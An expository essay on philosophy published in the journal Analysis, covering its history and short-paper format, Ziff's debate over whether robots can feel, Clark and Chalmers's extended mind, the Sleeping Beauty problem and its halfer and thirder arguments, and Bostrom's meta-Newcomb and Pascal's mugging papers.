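# The philosophy journal Analysis on self-location, decision puzzles and machine minds

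## The journal and its early papers on minds and machines, 1933 to 1998

*Analysis* is a British journal of analytic philosophy, a tradition that emphasizes explicit argument and the exact meaning of words. It has published very short papers since November 1933. The most famous is probably Edmund Gettier's three-page paper of 1963, which undermined the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Contributors have also long debated how to reason about one's own place in the world, how to choose in strange cases, and whether a machine could have a mind.

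### Four thousand words

A group of philosophers in Oxford, Cambridge and London planned the journal. In a notice in the British Institute of Philosophy's *Institute Notes*, they described a periodical of "very short contributions", each limited as far as possible to a single point, at one shilling an issue. Austin Duncan-Jones would edit it with the help of Susan Stebbing, C. A. Mace and Gilbert Ryle. The founders wanted discussion and promised to keep the wait between submission and publication as short as they could. Basil Blackwell of Oxford was the first publisher, and the firm kept the journal until Oxford University Press took over in January 2009. The Press publishes it for the Analysis Trust, a charity whose committee appoints the editors and sets general policy. The journal's home page lists Roger Clarke, Stacie Friend and Lee Walters as the current editors.

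Most of the current rules go back at least to 2016, when Chris Daly and David Liggins became editors. In a statement that the philosophy news site Daily Nous reprinted in *Analysis (the Philosophy Journal) to Broaden Scope*, they kept an absolute maximum of 4,000 words and said they preferred shorter papers, other things being equal. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Changes at the journal ANALYSIS?* (2017) remembered an earlier limit of 3,000. Daly and Liggins opened the journal to every area of philosophy, including its history, but said they would not print responses to papers from other journals because space was so scarce.

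*Analysis* still has the wider scope, since its *About the Journal* invites short papers in any area. The *Philosophy Journal Directory*, an undated guide for authors, gives the 4,000-word maximum and lists the journal's reviewing as triple anonymous, meaning that editors and referees do not know who wrote a paper and authors do not know who refereed it. The directory also gives *Analysis* a code that seems to mean "replies to this journal's articles only". That fits the 2016 rule, though the evidence for it is weaker than for the other two.

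A writer with 4,000 words can set up a case, draw a conclusion and answer an objection or two. Other people have to raise the remaining objections, and they have to do so in *Analysis*, since philosophy journals mostly take replies only to their own papers. In *Philosophy in Practice*, Ben Colburn, the Trust's secretary, gives the standard example, Adam Elga's five-page paper of 2000 on the Sleeping Beauty problem, and counts nineteen replies to it in the journal by 2015. The 2016 rule cannot explain those replies or the 1959 exchange about robots, because both came before it. The papers' brevity and the founders' taste for discussion are a better explanation.

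Colburn thinks the style works best where philosophers already agree on what the question is and how to answer it, without much help from other disciplines. He gives this as a reason the journal has published so little political and applied philosophy. The first such paper appeared in 1954, and his rough survey found only about 150 in the 67 years after it. Clearly defined invented cases, such as a coin toss and a sleeper, or a robot that acts tired, suit the format much better.

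The papers on self-location and on decision rely on three notions from probability theory. A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A *conditional credence* is one's credence in a claim on the supposition that another is true. It equals one's credence that both are true divided by one's credence in the supposition. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If someone rolls a fair die out of sight, your credence in a six should be 1/6, and your credence in a six on the supposition that the number is even should be 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. Someone then offers you a £3 ticket that pays £12 on a six. If we let pounds stand for value, buying it has an expected utility of (1/6 × 12) − 3 = −1, so you should decline. If you first learn that the number is even, the expected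 utility becomes (1/3 × 12) − 3 = +1, so you should buy.

### Could a robot feel tired?

In 1959 the American philosopher Paul Ziff published *The Feelings of Robots*, a five-page paper denying that a robot could literally feel anything. The philosopher Douglas Long, who defends a similar view, sets out the argument in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010). Ziff's robots are artefacts assembled from manufactured parts. They are "mechanisms, not organisms", so they can break down but cannot die. Ziff argues that only living creatures can literally have feelings, and therefore robots have none.

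The argument depends mainly on the premise about living creatures, which Ziff defended by appealing to language. He held that "feels tired" can only take a subject that refers to a living thing, so anyone who says "the robot feels tired" and means it literally contradicts themselves. He extended the point beyond feelings, claiming that robots may calculate but will not literally reason, and that they may voice apologies without making any.

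Ziff also argued that what a robot does depends on how it is programmed, and so on "the whim of the man who makes it". An engineer could build a robot that acts exhausted after lifting a feather, or cries out as if in pain when caressed. Nobody would take this behaviour as a sign of tiredness or pain. But a robot that groans under a heavy load is doing the same sort of thing, since its maker chose that response too. Ziff concluded that the only psychological truths involved are about the people who make robots.

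Two replies, each about two pages long, followed back to back in the same volume: *Professor Ziff on Robots* by J. J. C. Smart and *Robots Incorporated* by his brother Ninian. J. J. C. Smart, already a leading materialist about the mind, argued in another journal that year that sensations are brain processes. Anyone who accepts that will find Ziff's contrast between mechanisms and organisms unhelpful, because a person is then also a physical mechanism, and one that feels. The dispute has had a modest revival. In *"The Feeling of Robots" Debate*, Okamoto (2018) revisits Ziff's thesis and J. J. C. Smart's case against it, and notes that Ziff's argument does not depend on any particular technology, which would mean that better robots will not refute it.

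Keith Gunderson took up the theme in *Analysis* in 1963 with *Interview with a Robot*, and the following year he published a parody in the journal *Mind* that bears on Ziff's programming argument. It mocked Alan Turing's proposal that we judge whether a machine thinks by whether its typed answers pass for a person's. Gunderson imagined a game in which you put your foot through a hole in a wall and try to tell, from the way someone steps on your toe, whether a man or a woman is on the other side. Then a box of rocks replaces the person, with an electric eye that triggers the release of a rock onto your toe at the right moment. You may well fail to notice the change, but it does not follow that the rocks share any ability with the people. The parody supports half of Ziff's case by showing that a matching performance can come from the wrong kind of source, but it gives no reason to think that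 the right kind must be alive.

Hilary Putnam gave the fullest answer to Ziff, though not in *Analysis*. In *Robots*, a paper for an American Philosophical Association symposium, Putnam (1964) reported an argument that Ziff had used in conversation, adding that Ziff might not hold it in quite that form. It closely resembles Ziff's 1959 argument. If something in your garden looked and grew like a flower but turned out on dissection to consist of gears, wheels and vacuum tubes, you would call it a clever mechanism and not an unusual plant. On this argument, structure decides whether a thing is alive, however it behaves. A robot has the wrong structure, and what is not alive cannot be conscious.

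Putnam tested this on Oscar, a robot "psychologically isomorphic" to human beings, meaning that the same psychological theory, with the same states related in the same ways to one another and to behaviour, is the best account of both Oscar and us. This requires much more than acting alike. One can then ask which of Ziff's considerations about robots supports his conclusion: the programming, the lack of life, or the use of words.

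The fact that a robot is programmed does little to show that it isn't conscious. Putnam observed that the worry fits a robot whose brain is a library of ready-made routines, which could not learn anything its programmer did not know. But Oscar might start out as helpless as a baby and pick up a culture from the people around him. If he then made up a joke, we would not be laughing at the programmer's wit. Conscious beings could also have been designed. If we found out that superintelligent creators had made us and foreseen our every remark, we would not conclude that we had never been conscious. Ziff's feather case shows that behaviour is poor evidence of feeling when a designer has picked it for effect, but Ziff wanted to show that robots could not have feelings at all. He would have said the same of a robot that had learned everything it did, since it would still be a mechanism.

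Life matters more to Ziff. As Putnam read him, if the android were made of something soft and protoplasm-like, with a sufficiently lifelike structure, we could say that someone had synthesised life, and the objection would lapse. Putnam found this hard to accept, because it meant that two artefacts could obey the same psychology and have equally detailed programs, yet one would be conscious and the other not, only because of what they were made of. He also thought the flower example was misleading. Plants hardly behave at all, so we naturally judge them by their structure. When something acts like an animal or a person, there is much more reason to consider how its behaviour is organised.

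A defender of Ziff therefore needs some reason why life should matter, and Long supplies one that Ziff did not. Living creatures need things like food and shelter, and their movements mean something to us because we know roughly what they are after. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that the idea of pain can get a grip on a wriggling fly but not on a stone. Long adds that the idea loses its grip on a realistic artificial beetle, crawling over a tabletop on a watch battery, once we know it is not a real one. In his view, any goals a robot has belong to its designers. This is a better argument than Ziff's, though it may show that what matters is having needs of one's own rather than being alive. We would then have to ask whether a machine has such needs, and it is not obvious that only cells can have them. Long himself quotes Jay Rosenberg, who thought that a rational machine's material should matter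 no more than its colour and called the opposite view "protoplasmic chauvinism".

Ziff's case therefore rests on the use of words. Long agrees that the thesis is semantic and not empirical, which is why Ziff could be so brief about it. But English speakers had only ever said "feels tired" of living things, and that may show only that they had never met a plausible alternative. Putnam pointed out that readers can follow science fiction about robots that fall in love or hate human beings, whereas nobody can follow a story about a married bachelor. So "Oscar is alive" may be false without being a contradiction. I would not rely heavily on this argument, if only because people can seem to imagine impossible things. Still, it was Ziff who claimed a contradiction, and fluent speakers do not seem to hear one.

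Putnam thought that the arguments for and against Oscar's being conscious had all failed, and that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". He held that until we decide whether to treat such robots as fellow members of our linguistic community, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. He preferred to let the robots in, since discrimination by the hardness of body parts seemed to him as silly as discrimination by skin colour. Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper at the symposium, thought him "too ready to give robots the vote". A real difficulty for Putnam's view is that other people do not seem able to settle whether Oscar is in pain by deciding how to talk about him.

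### Otto's notebook

If organisation matters more than material, part of a mind might lie outside the head. Andy Clark and David Chalmers explored this possibility in *The Extended Mind*, which *Analysis* published in 1998. They began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had found that turning a shape 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second, while turning it on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often turn the shape on the screen to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a neural implant that turns the shape just as fast. Most people would count what the implant does as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers could see no good reason to treat the button differently.

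They generalised this into what philosophers now call the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of the cognitive process if it works in a way that we would readily call cognitive inside the head. We are to judge it without regard to its location, and it need not resemble a brain.

The famous case concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook where he writes down whatever he needs to know. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers.

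One could say instead that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed the belief about the street when he read it. Clark and Chalmers replied that this adds an unnecessary step. Nobody explains Inga's walk by her belief that the address is in her memory. Otto uses his notebook so constantly that an explanation of his walk doesn't need to mention it either.

Not every written record qualifies. They listed four features of Otto's notebook:

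- It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts on such matters without consulting it.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- When he retrieves an entry, he automatically endorses it.
- He consciously endorsed the entry at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the fourth condition, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, since people can pick up beliefs without ever doing so. The other three conditions are enough to exclude a library book that someone might look at one day.

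Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made the most influential objection in the journal *Philosophical Psychology* in 2001. They argued that Clark and Chalmers wrongly infer that an object is part of a person's thinking from its close coupling to that person. They also proposed that thinking must involve states that have meaning in their own right. They said brain states pass this test, but the ink marks in the notebook fail it because their meaning depends on people's agreement about how to read them.

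Clark answered in *Analysis* in 2005. He imagined Martians whose biological memory stores images of text, which they can call up and read later. The stored text would depend on convention, as Otto's notes do, yet we would surely count it as part of the Martians' memory. On coupling, he argued that a close connection gives the notebook a role in a larger system that remembers, but does not make the paper itself think, just as a single neuron does not think.

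The reply works better against the demand for built-in meaning than against an objection from Robert Rupert (2004). Rupert pointed out that human memory has a distinctive profile. For instance, people remember material better when they have generated it themselves, and a notebook shows no such effect. How much this matters depends on how finely one describes the role of memory. Otto and Inga match if the role is described as "stored information that guides action", but not if it is described in the detail that psychologists measure. The parity principle does not specify which level of description to use.

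Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI, which produces text or images on request. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), he argued that people have always built thinking systems out of brains, bodies and tools, and he compared present fears about AI with Plato's worry that writing would ruin memory. He cited evidence that human players of the board game Go became more inventive after superhuman programs appeared. He wrote that users need to learn when to rely on these tools and when to check them, a skill he called extended cognitive hygiene.

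That advice fits poorly with the conditions set in 1998. Otto's notebook counted as memory partly because he had written the entries himself and accepted them automatically. A chatbot writes new sentences that its user has never endorsed, and some of them are false. Under the 1998 conditions, a user who checks each answer is consulting a tool. A user who believes every answer comes closer to having an extended mind, but this is undesirable because they would also believe the false ones.

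## Sleeping Beauty and belief about one's place in time, 2000 to 2011

A *self-locating belief* is a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. Someone can know a railway timetable and still not know whether it is noon yet. The two kinds of belief rarely interfere with each other, but in the Sleeping Beauty problem, uncertainty about what day it is seems to affect how confident one should be that a coin landed heads.

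In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Elga (2000) described an experiment that later writers present this way. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days. They use a fair coin to decide how many times to wake her. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all of this, but she can't tell from anything in the room which day it is. The problem is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

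One answer is 1/2. The coin is fair, and Beauty already knew that she would wake up, so she has learned nothing. The other answer is 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, they would wake her about 500 times after heads and about 1,000 times after tails, so about a third of her wakings would follow heads. Philosophers call people who give these answers *halfers* and *thirders*.

The problem existed before Elga wrote about it. He credited the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had first learned of such examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had included a version in a 1997 paper on decisions by people with imperfect memory. They gave reasons for both answers without choosing between them.

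### Elga's argument for 1/3

When Beauty wakes, she knows that she is in one of three situations:

- H1: the coin lands heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin lands tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin lands tails and it is Tuesday.

Only H1 involves heads, so her credence in heads is her credence in H1. Elga argued in two steps that all three situations deserve equal credence.

Elga first compares T1 with T2. Suppose someone tells Beauty that the coin landed tails. T1 and T2 feel exactly the same to her, and the same facts about the world hold in both. They differ only in which day it is, so she should divide her credence equally between them. Her credence after learning "tails" should match her earlier credence conditional on tails, so she should already have given T1 and T2 equal credence when she woke. This step needs only a very restricted principle of indifference, which covers positions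 within a single world that a person cannot tell apart. The simulation argument also involves this kind of uncertainty.

The second step compares H1 with T1. The researchers need the coin only to decide about Tuesday, so they could toss it after the Monday waking. Elga thought this change should not affect what Beauty believes. If she wakes and then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. H1 and T1 are therefore equally likely given that it is Monday, so her credences in them were also equal when she woke. Her credences in H1, T1 and T2 are then all equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/3.

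Beauty's credence in heads therefore falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday. Elga accepted that she gains no new information in the meantime, in the sense that she rules out no further possible worlds. Her mind has not been impaired either, since the researchers give her the drug only after the first waking. However, the time has become relevant to whether the coin lands heads. If she had been unsure on Sunday whether it was 1:01 or 1:02, finding out would not have changed her credence in heads. When she wakes, her credence in heads is 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday and 0 on the supposition that it is Tuesday. Her credence that it is Monday is 2/3, so her overall credence in heads is (2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3.

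One of the two lessons Elga drew concerns Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, which says roughly that if you are certain what credence you will have tomorrow, you should have it today. The principle needs exceptions for people who expect to learn something or to lose their wits. Neither exception covers Elga's example. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2, yet she is certain that it will be 1/3 on Monday, with no new information and no mishap in between.

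The other lesson is about changing one's beliefs over time. The standard rule, *conditionalization*, says that when you learn something, your new credence in any claim should equal your old credence in it conditional on what you learned. This works badly for beliefs about the present. Darren Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, gives the example of someone who is certain that it is January and will soon believe that it is February. Conditionalization cannot produce that change, because it never makes you less certain of something you were certain of. David Lewis had proposed representing such beliefs with *centred worlds*, possible worlds with a particular person and time marked in them. He asked what difference this would make to decision theory and answered, "Not much." Elga replied that it raises at least one new question, about how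 a rational person should update.

### David Lewis's argument for 1/2

Lewis's *Sleeping Beauty: reply to Elga* appeared in *Analysis* the following year. Lewis agreed with most of Elga's premises. Both held that Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday is 1/2, that T1 and T2 deserve equal credence, and that it does not matter whether the researchers toss the coin before or after the Monday waking. They also agreed that if Beauty learns that it is Monday, she should conditionalize on H1-or-T1.

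Lewis added the premise, which Elga rejects, that only new relevant evidence should change a credence. When Beauty wakes, her evidence is that she is in H1, T1 or T2. She was going to be in one of them however the coin landed, so this evidence is not relevant to heads. Her credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2, which means H1 gets 1/2 and T1 and T2 get 1/4 each. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

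| Beauty's credence | Elga | David Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, on Sunday | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| H1, on waking | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| T1, on waking | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| T2, on waking | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Heads, after learning that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Elga keeps the claim that Beauty should have credence 1/2 in heads once she knows that it is Monday, and gives up the claim that only new evidence should change her credence. Lewis does the opposite. Given what they agree on, the two claims are incompatible, because ruling out a tails possibility has to raise the credence in heads. Some philosophers, including Nick Bostrom, nonetheless hold that her credence should be 1/2 both before and after she learns the day. These "double halfers" have to modify the usual rule for updating.

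Lewis's figure of 2/3 is hard to believe, because it means Beauty thinks heads is twice as likely as tails even though she knows that the coin is fair and that nobody has tossed it yet. Lewis himself had formulated the *Principal Principle*, according to which we should match our credences to known chances. He pointed out that it does not apply to people with evidence about the future, such as a message from a reliable prophet. In his view, Beauty gets such evidence when she learns that it is Monday, namely that she is not now in the future.

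But a prophet's message depends on what will happen, and nothing about Monday depends on the later toss. The difficulty is clearer with bets. Suppose the researchers repeat the experiment many times, tell Beauty each Monday what day it is, and offer her one ticket for 60p that pays £1 on heads. If her credence in heads is 2/3, she expects to gain nearly 7p per ticket. But she gets one offer per experiment however the coin lands, so only half the tickets win and she loses an average of 10p on each.

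The thirder has to give up Reflection, which looks like a serious problem, but the halfer may have to give it up as well. In *Stalnaker on Sleeping Beauty*, Weatherson (2011) considers what Beauty should think on Wednesday, after the experiment, if she still remembers her last waking. If the coin landed tails, that waking was on Tuesday, so she can rule out a Monday waking after tails (T1). A halfer who had Lewis's credences during that waking then moves to 2/3 in heads, and she could have predicted this on Sunday. She could stay at 1/2 only if she had given T1 no credence at all, which nobody wants to say. A thirder who updates in the same way goes from 1/3 back to 1/2.

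### Delayed memories and bets

Cian Dorr offered a different argument for 1/3 in *Analysis* in 2002. In his version, the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands. If it lands tails, the drug destroys her memory of Monday, as before. If it lands heads, she gets a weaker drug that delays the memory by a minute. When she first wakes, she gives a credence of 1/4 to each of four possibilities: heads and Monday, heads and Tuesday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. If a minute passes and no memories return, she can rule out heads and Tuesday. Nothing favours any of the other three, so each rises to 1/3. Dorr then argued that this minute should make no difference, so her credence in heads should also be 1/3 in the original case.

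Bradley (2003), in *Sleeping Beauty*, accepted Dorr's reasoning about the new case but denied that it applies to the original one. In Dorr's version, Beauty might have had a flood of memories, which would have proved that the coin landed heads, so the absence of those memories supports tails. In the original case, however, she can never find out that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, because she would be asleep.

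Bradley found a real difference between the cases, and a halfer can consistently rely on it. But the halfer must then accept a sudden jump in Beauty's credence in heads, which should be 1/2 with no delay but end up at 1/3 with a delay of even a hundredth of a second. People who already think that being awake is evidence for tails will find that jump absurd, and others may not mind it.

Dorr explains his reason for waking Beauty on both days in an unpublished paper, *A challenge for halfers*. He thinks 1/3 is exactly right only if the expected total amount of conscious, rational life does not depend on the coin. This hardly matters in a world full of other people. But if Beauty knew that she was the only rational being in the universe and that tails would double her conscious life, Dorr would tell her to answer 1/2.

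Other thirders appealed to betting. Suppose that at every waking Beauty can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. If she always buys, she buys one ticket after heads and two after tails. At a price of *x* pounds, her expected gain as seen on Sunday is 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × 2*x*, which is zero when *x* = 1/3. The fair price is therefore a third of a pound, and these thirders took this as evidence that her credence in heads should be 1/3.

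However, this calculation used a credence of 1/2. A halfer who realises on waking that she will make the same choice at any other waking gets the same price by the same calculation. A thirder who considers only the ticket in front of her gets 1/3 × (1 − *x*) − 2/3 × *x*, which is also zero at 1/3. They therefore agree on the price of the bet despite having different credences in heads. Arntzenius (2002), in *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty*, accordingly argued for distinguishing a person's degrees of belief from the odds she should accept. Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb made a similar point in *Analysis* in 2006, against Christopher Hitchcock's betting argument for 1/3. If someone will secretly double your stake whenever a fair coin lands tails, you should refuse to bet on heads at even odds, but you should still think heads and tails equally likely.

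### A waking that might not happen

White (2006), in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, challenged thirders with a harder version of the problem. He replaced each scheduled waking with a device that has only a chance *c* of waking Beauty when the researchers switch it on. They switch it on once after heads and twice after tails. If *c* is 1, this is the original problem. If *c* is less than 1, Beauty might sleep through the whole experiment, so even a halfer must admit that she learns something when she wakes, namely that she has woken at least once. This is more likely after tails, because the device then has two chances to wake her.

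The probability of at least one waking is *c* after heads. After tails it is 1 − (1 − *c*)², or 2*c* − *c*². Since heads and tails began equal, a halfer who conditionalizes on having woken at least once gets:

credence in heads = *c* / (*c* + 2*c* − *c*²) = 1/(3 − *c*)

When *c* = 1 this is 1/2, the usual halfer answer. When *c* = 0.5 it is 0.4, and as *c* nears zero it approaches 1/3.

Elga's two steps seem to work just as well with the device. If the coin lands tails, the device has the same chance of waking Beauty on either day, so T1 and T2 remain equal. If she learns that it is Monday, she still knows that the coin is fair and has not been tossed. The thirder's answer is then 1/3 for every value of *c*. White thought this could not be right, because the smaller *c* is, the more strongly waking at some point in the experiment favours tails, and her credence ought to reflect this.

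He also gave a more dramatic version, in which *c* is 0.1 and the researchers use the device on one day after heads but on twenty-five days after tails. The chance of at least one waking is 10% after heads and about 93% after tails. A halfer's credence in heads therefore falls to about 0.10, but it would stay at 1/2 if the device were perfectly reliable. A thirder's credence is 1/26 in both cases.

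Horgan (2007), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, replied that White had left out part of Beauty's evidence. She learns that she has woken *today*, not merely that she has woken at least once. On Horgan's method, she first sets this fact aside and gives 1/4 to each combination of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. The chance of a waking today is *c* in three of these cases, and zero if the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. When she then takes her waking into account, her credence in each of the three becomes (*c*/4)/(3*c*/4), which is 1/3. Because *c* cancels, the reliability of the device makes no difference.

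Not every thirder can give this answer. Elga had said that Beauty gains no new information, and Horgan agreed that White's case is a serious problem for anyone who says that. Horgan's own method also has a drawback, because Beauty must begin by giving a credence of 1/4 to a situation in which she would be fast asleep, although she can reason only while awake. Weatherson describes a related way in which Stalnaker reached 1/3. Beauty cannot yet have thoughts about this particular waking on Sunday, but on Monday she can, and she rules out that it is a Tuesday waking after heads. This avoids treating sleep as something she might have been experiencing, but Stalnaker still has to explain why the four possibilities should start out equally probable.

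Dorr used White's method to argue against the halfers. Suppose Beauty's room has a skylight, and each day the weather is equally likely to be any of *n* kinds, regardless of the weather the day before. When she wakes and sees rain, she learns that she wakes at least once on a rainy day. This is more likely with two wakings than with one, so it favours tails. If she updates in White's way, her credence in heads becomes *n*/(3*n* − 1), which is 1/2 when there is only one kind of weather, 2/5 when there are two, and about 0.34 when there are ten.

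No two real wakings are exactly alike, because the shadows on the ceiling, the traffic noise and Beauty's hunger all vary. On White's method, then, a halfer in any realistic version of the experiment should have a credence in heads close to 1/3. The result is stranger if Beauty keeps her eyes shut for a moment after she wakes, because she should then have a credence of 1/2 while knowing that she will lower it as soon as she opens her eyes, whatever she sees. This is a worse problem than the one White raised for thirders, because it comes from the halfer's own rule for using evidence.

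### Many worlds

In *Quantum Sleeping Beauty* (2007), Peter Lewis argued that the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem has consequences for physics. On the many-worlds, or Everettian, interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Someone who measures the spin of a suitable particle splits into two successors, one who sees "up" and one who sees "down". Under quantum theory, she must still assign a probability of 1/2 to each result beforehand, and defenders of the interpretation have worked hard to explain how she can.

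Peter Lewis compared an observer of a quantum measurement, as the many-worlds interpretation describes her, with a simplified Beauty, whom researchers wake on both Monday and Tuesday without tossing a coin. Each has two later selves, who share her past but not each other's memories. If the observer wears a blindfold, her successors do not know which branch they are on, just as Beauty does not know the day. Lewis saw no good reason to treat the two differently. Beauty is certain on Sunday that she will wake on both days, so if we treat the observer like her, the observer should be certain of seeing both results. That contradicts quantum theory. If we instead treat Beauty like the observer, she should act on Sunday as if a second fair coin would decide between Monday and Tuesday. In the full puzzle she would then expect one waking whichever way the first coin landed, and a waking would be no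 evidence for tails. Lewis concluded that anyone who accepts many worlds must be a halfer.

David Papineau and Víctor Durà-Vilà replied in *A thirder and an Everettian* (2009). They agreed that the two situations feel alike but denied that this settles the probabilities. Everettians assign a probability of 1/2 where reality itself branches. After tails, Beauty has a single future that contains both wakings, so she should be certain of each. An Everettian can therefore reason about the original puzzle the same way as anyone else.

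Peter Lewis answered that the two cases give the person the same evidence, so the difference in metaphysics should not matter. In *Reply to Lewis* (2009), Papineau and Durà-Vilà appealed to the Principal Principle, which says that rational credences follow objective probabilities. They argued that for an Everettian those probabilities exist only where there is quantum branching. This seems enough to show that the two positions are consistent, but it assumes that Everettians can make sense of objective probability when every outcome happens, which many of their critics doubt.

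### How philosophers divide

Papineau and Durà-Vilà wrote in 2009 that the overwhelming majority of philosophers were thirders, and that David Lewis was the only definite halfer they knew of in print. Thirders also kept finding new arguments. In *An objectivist argument for thirdism* (2008), Arico, Ballantyne and colleagues, a group of sixteen writing as the Oscar Seminar, tried to derive 1/3 from a theory of objective probability, whereas most earlier writers had started from degrees of belief.

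Thirders had a far smaller lead in the 2020 survey of professional philosophers than in print. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 27.74% of respondents accepting or leaning towards 1/3 and 18.65% favouring 1/2, a ratio of about three to two. The remaining 53.61% come under "other", which includes people who are undecided. These percentages cover 429 philosophers, and another 702 skipped the question or said they did not know enough about it. The lead in print may have been larger because someone who thinks the answer is obviously 1/2 has less reason to write a paper about it.

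## Decision puzzles and the simulation argument, 2001 to 2011

Halfers and thirders can accept the same bets despite disagreeing about the coin. Newcomb's problem produces a different kind of disagreement, in which people can choose differently even when they agree on all the probabilities. The University of Notre Dame lecture notes *Newcomb’s problem* trace it to William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Laboratory in California. The philosopher Robert Nozick credited Newcomb when he first discussed the problem in print.

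### Newcomb's boxes and a second predictor

You may take only box B, or both box B and box A, which holds $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1 million in B if he expected you to take only B, and has left it empty if he expected you to take both. If he is right 90% of the time, people who take only B get $900,000 on average and people who take both get $101,000, which seems a good reason to take only B. But the contents of B are already fixed, so whether or not it holds the million, you get $1,000 more by taking both. *Causal decision theorists* think you should judge an act by what it would bring about, so they take both.

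*The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001), a two-page paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, adds a second predictor to Newcomb's problem. Predictor may have already put a million in box B or left it empty, as in the usual story, or he may wait until you choose and then put the million in B only if you took B alone. He moves first about half the time. Metapredictor, who has an excellent record of predicting both of you, tells you that either you will take both boxes and Predictor will move after you, or you will take only B and Predictor has already moved.

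Someone who goes by the odds takes only B and gets the $1 million. A causal decision theorist, however, has reason to abandon whichever plan she adopts. If she plans to take both boxes, she should expect Predictor to wait and see what she does. Her choice would then determine what goes into B, so she would get $1 million by taking B alone but only $1,000 by taking both. If she plans to take only B, she should think that Predictor has already moved. Her choice would then have no effect on what is in B, so she would gain $1,000 by taking both.

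Bostrom left the puzzle there, but the two reasons for switching are far from equal. Taking only B gains her $999,000 if Predictor has yet to move, while taking both gains her $1,000 if he has already moved. Her credence that he has yet to move is the same as her credence that she will take both. The two reasons balance when that credence is 1 in 1,000, and at any higher figure she should take only B. She could therefore settle at 99.9% confidence that she will take only B, but both choices would then look equally good to her, and the theory still would not determine which she should make.

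### The mugger's offer

Both sides in Newcomb's problem can agree that one should maximise expected utility, and disagree only about how to calculate it. Pascal's mugging is a problem for the rule itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, named the problem in his 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he is not paid. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

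Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise. Suppose your wallet is worth 10 units of value to you, and a stranger offers you 10¹⁷ units tomorrow in return for it. You are nearly certain that he is lying, and your credence that he will deliver is one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). The promise is still worth 10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁷ = 100 units in expectation, so handing over the wallet gains you 90 units in expectation. If your credence were a million times lower, he could keep the expected value the same by promising a million times more.

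Bostrom wrote his paper as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger in a dark alley. Pascal resists the mugger's offers of money because he thinks larger repayments are less likely. He gives perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will bring back ten times what is in the wallet, but a much smaller chance that he will bring back 2,000 times as much, since he doubts that the man has that kind of money. The mugger then says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can supply any finite amount of happy life. He asks how likely it is that he has such powers and would keep a promise of any size. Pascal's mistake is to answer one in 10 quadrillion, which gives every promise the same probability. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day, and Pascal hands it over because the expected surplus is 99 days.

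Pascal could have kept lowering his credence as the promises grew, but Yudkowsky thought the standard formal methods would not lower it fast enough. They give a hypothesis a higher starting probability the shorter the computer program that describes it. The enormous number 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write, so the probability falls much more slowly than the stakes rise. Another option is to penalise hypotheses that would take a lot of computing. Yudkowsky called this "a hack that solves the problem" but doubted that it was true, since it would also favour the view that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop. It also helps little to say that the mugger might equally well reward people who refuse. The two chances would have to cancel exactly, because any difference between them gets multiplied by the same enormous number.

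A ceiling on value stops the mugger. If nothing can be worth more than 10¹⁵ units, a promise that Pascal believes with credence 10⁻¹⁵ is worth at most 1 unit, and his wallet is worth 10. But if the value of saving lives also has a ceiling, then saving some number of lives is worth 99.9% of the maximum. Someone who could save that many for certain would have to turn down a 99.9% chance of saving a billion times as many. Bostrom's Pascal cannot accept a ceiling anyway, because he thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good.

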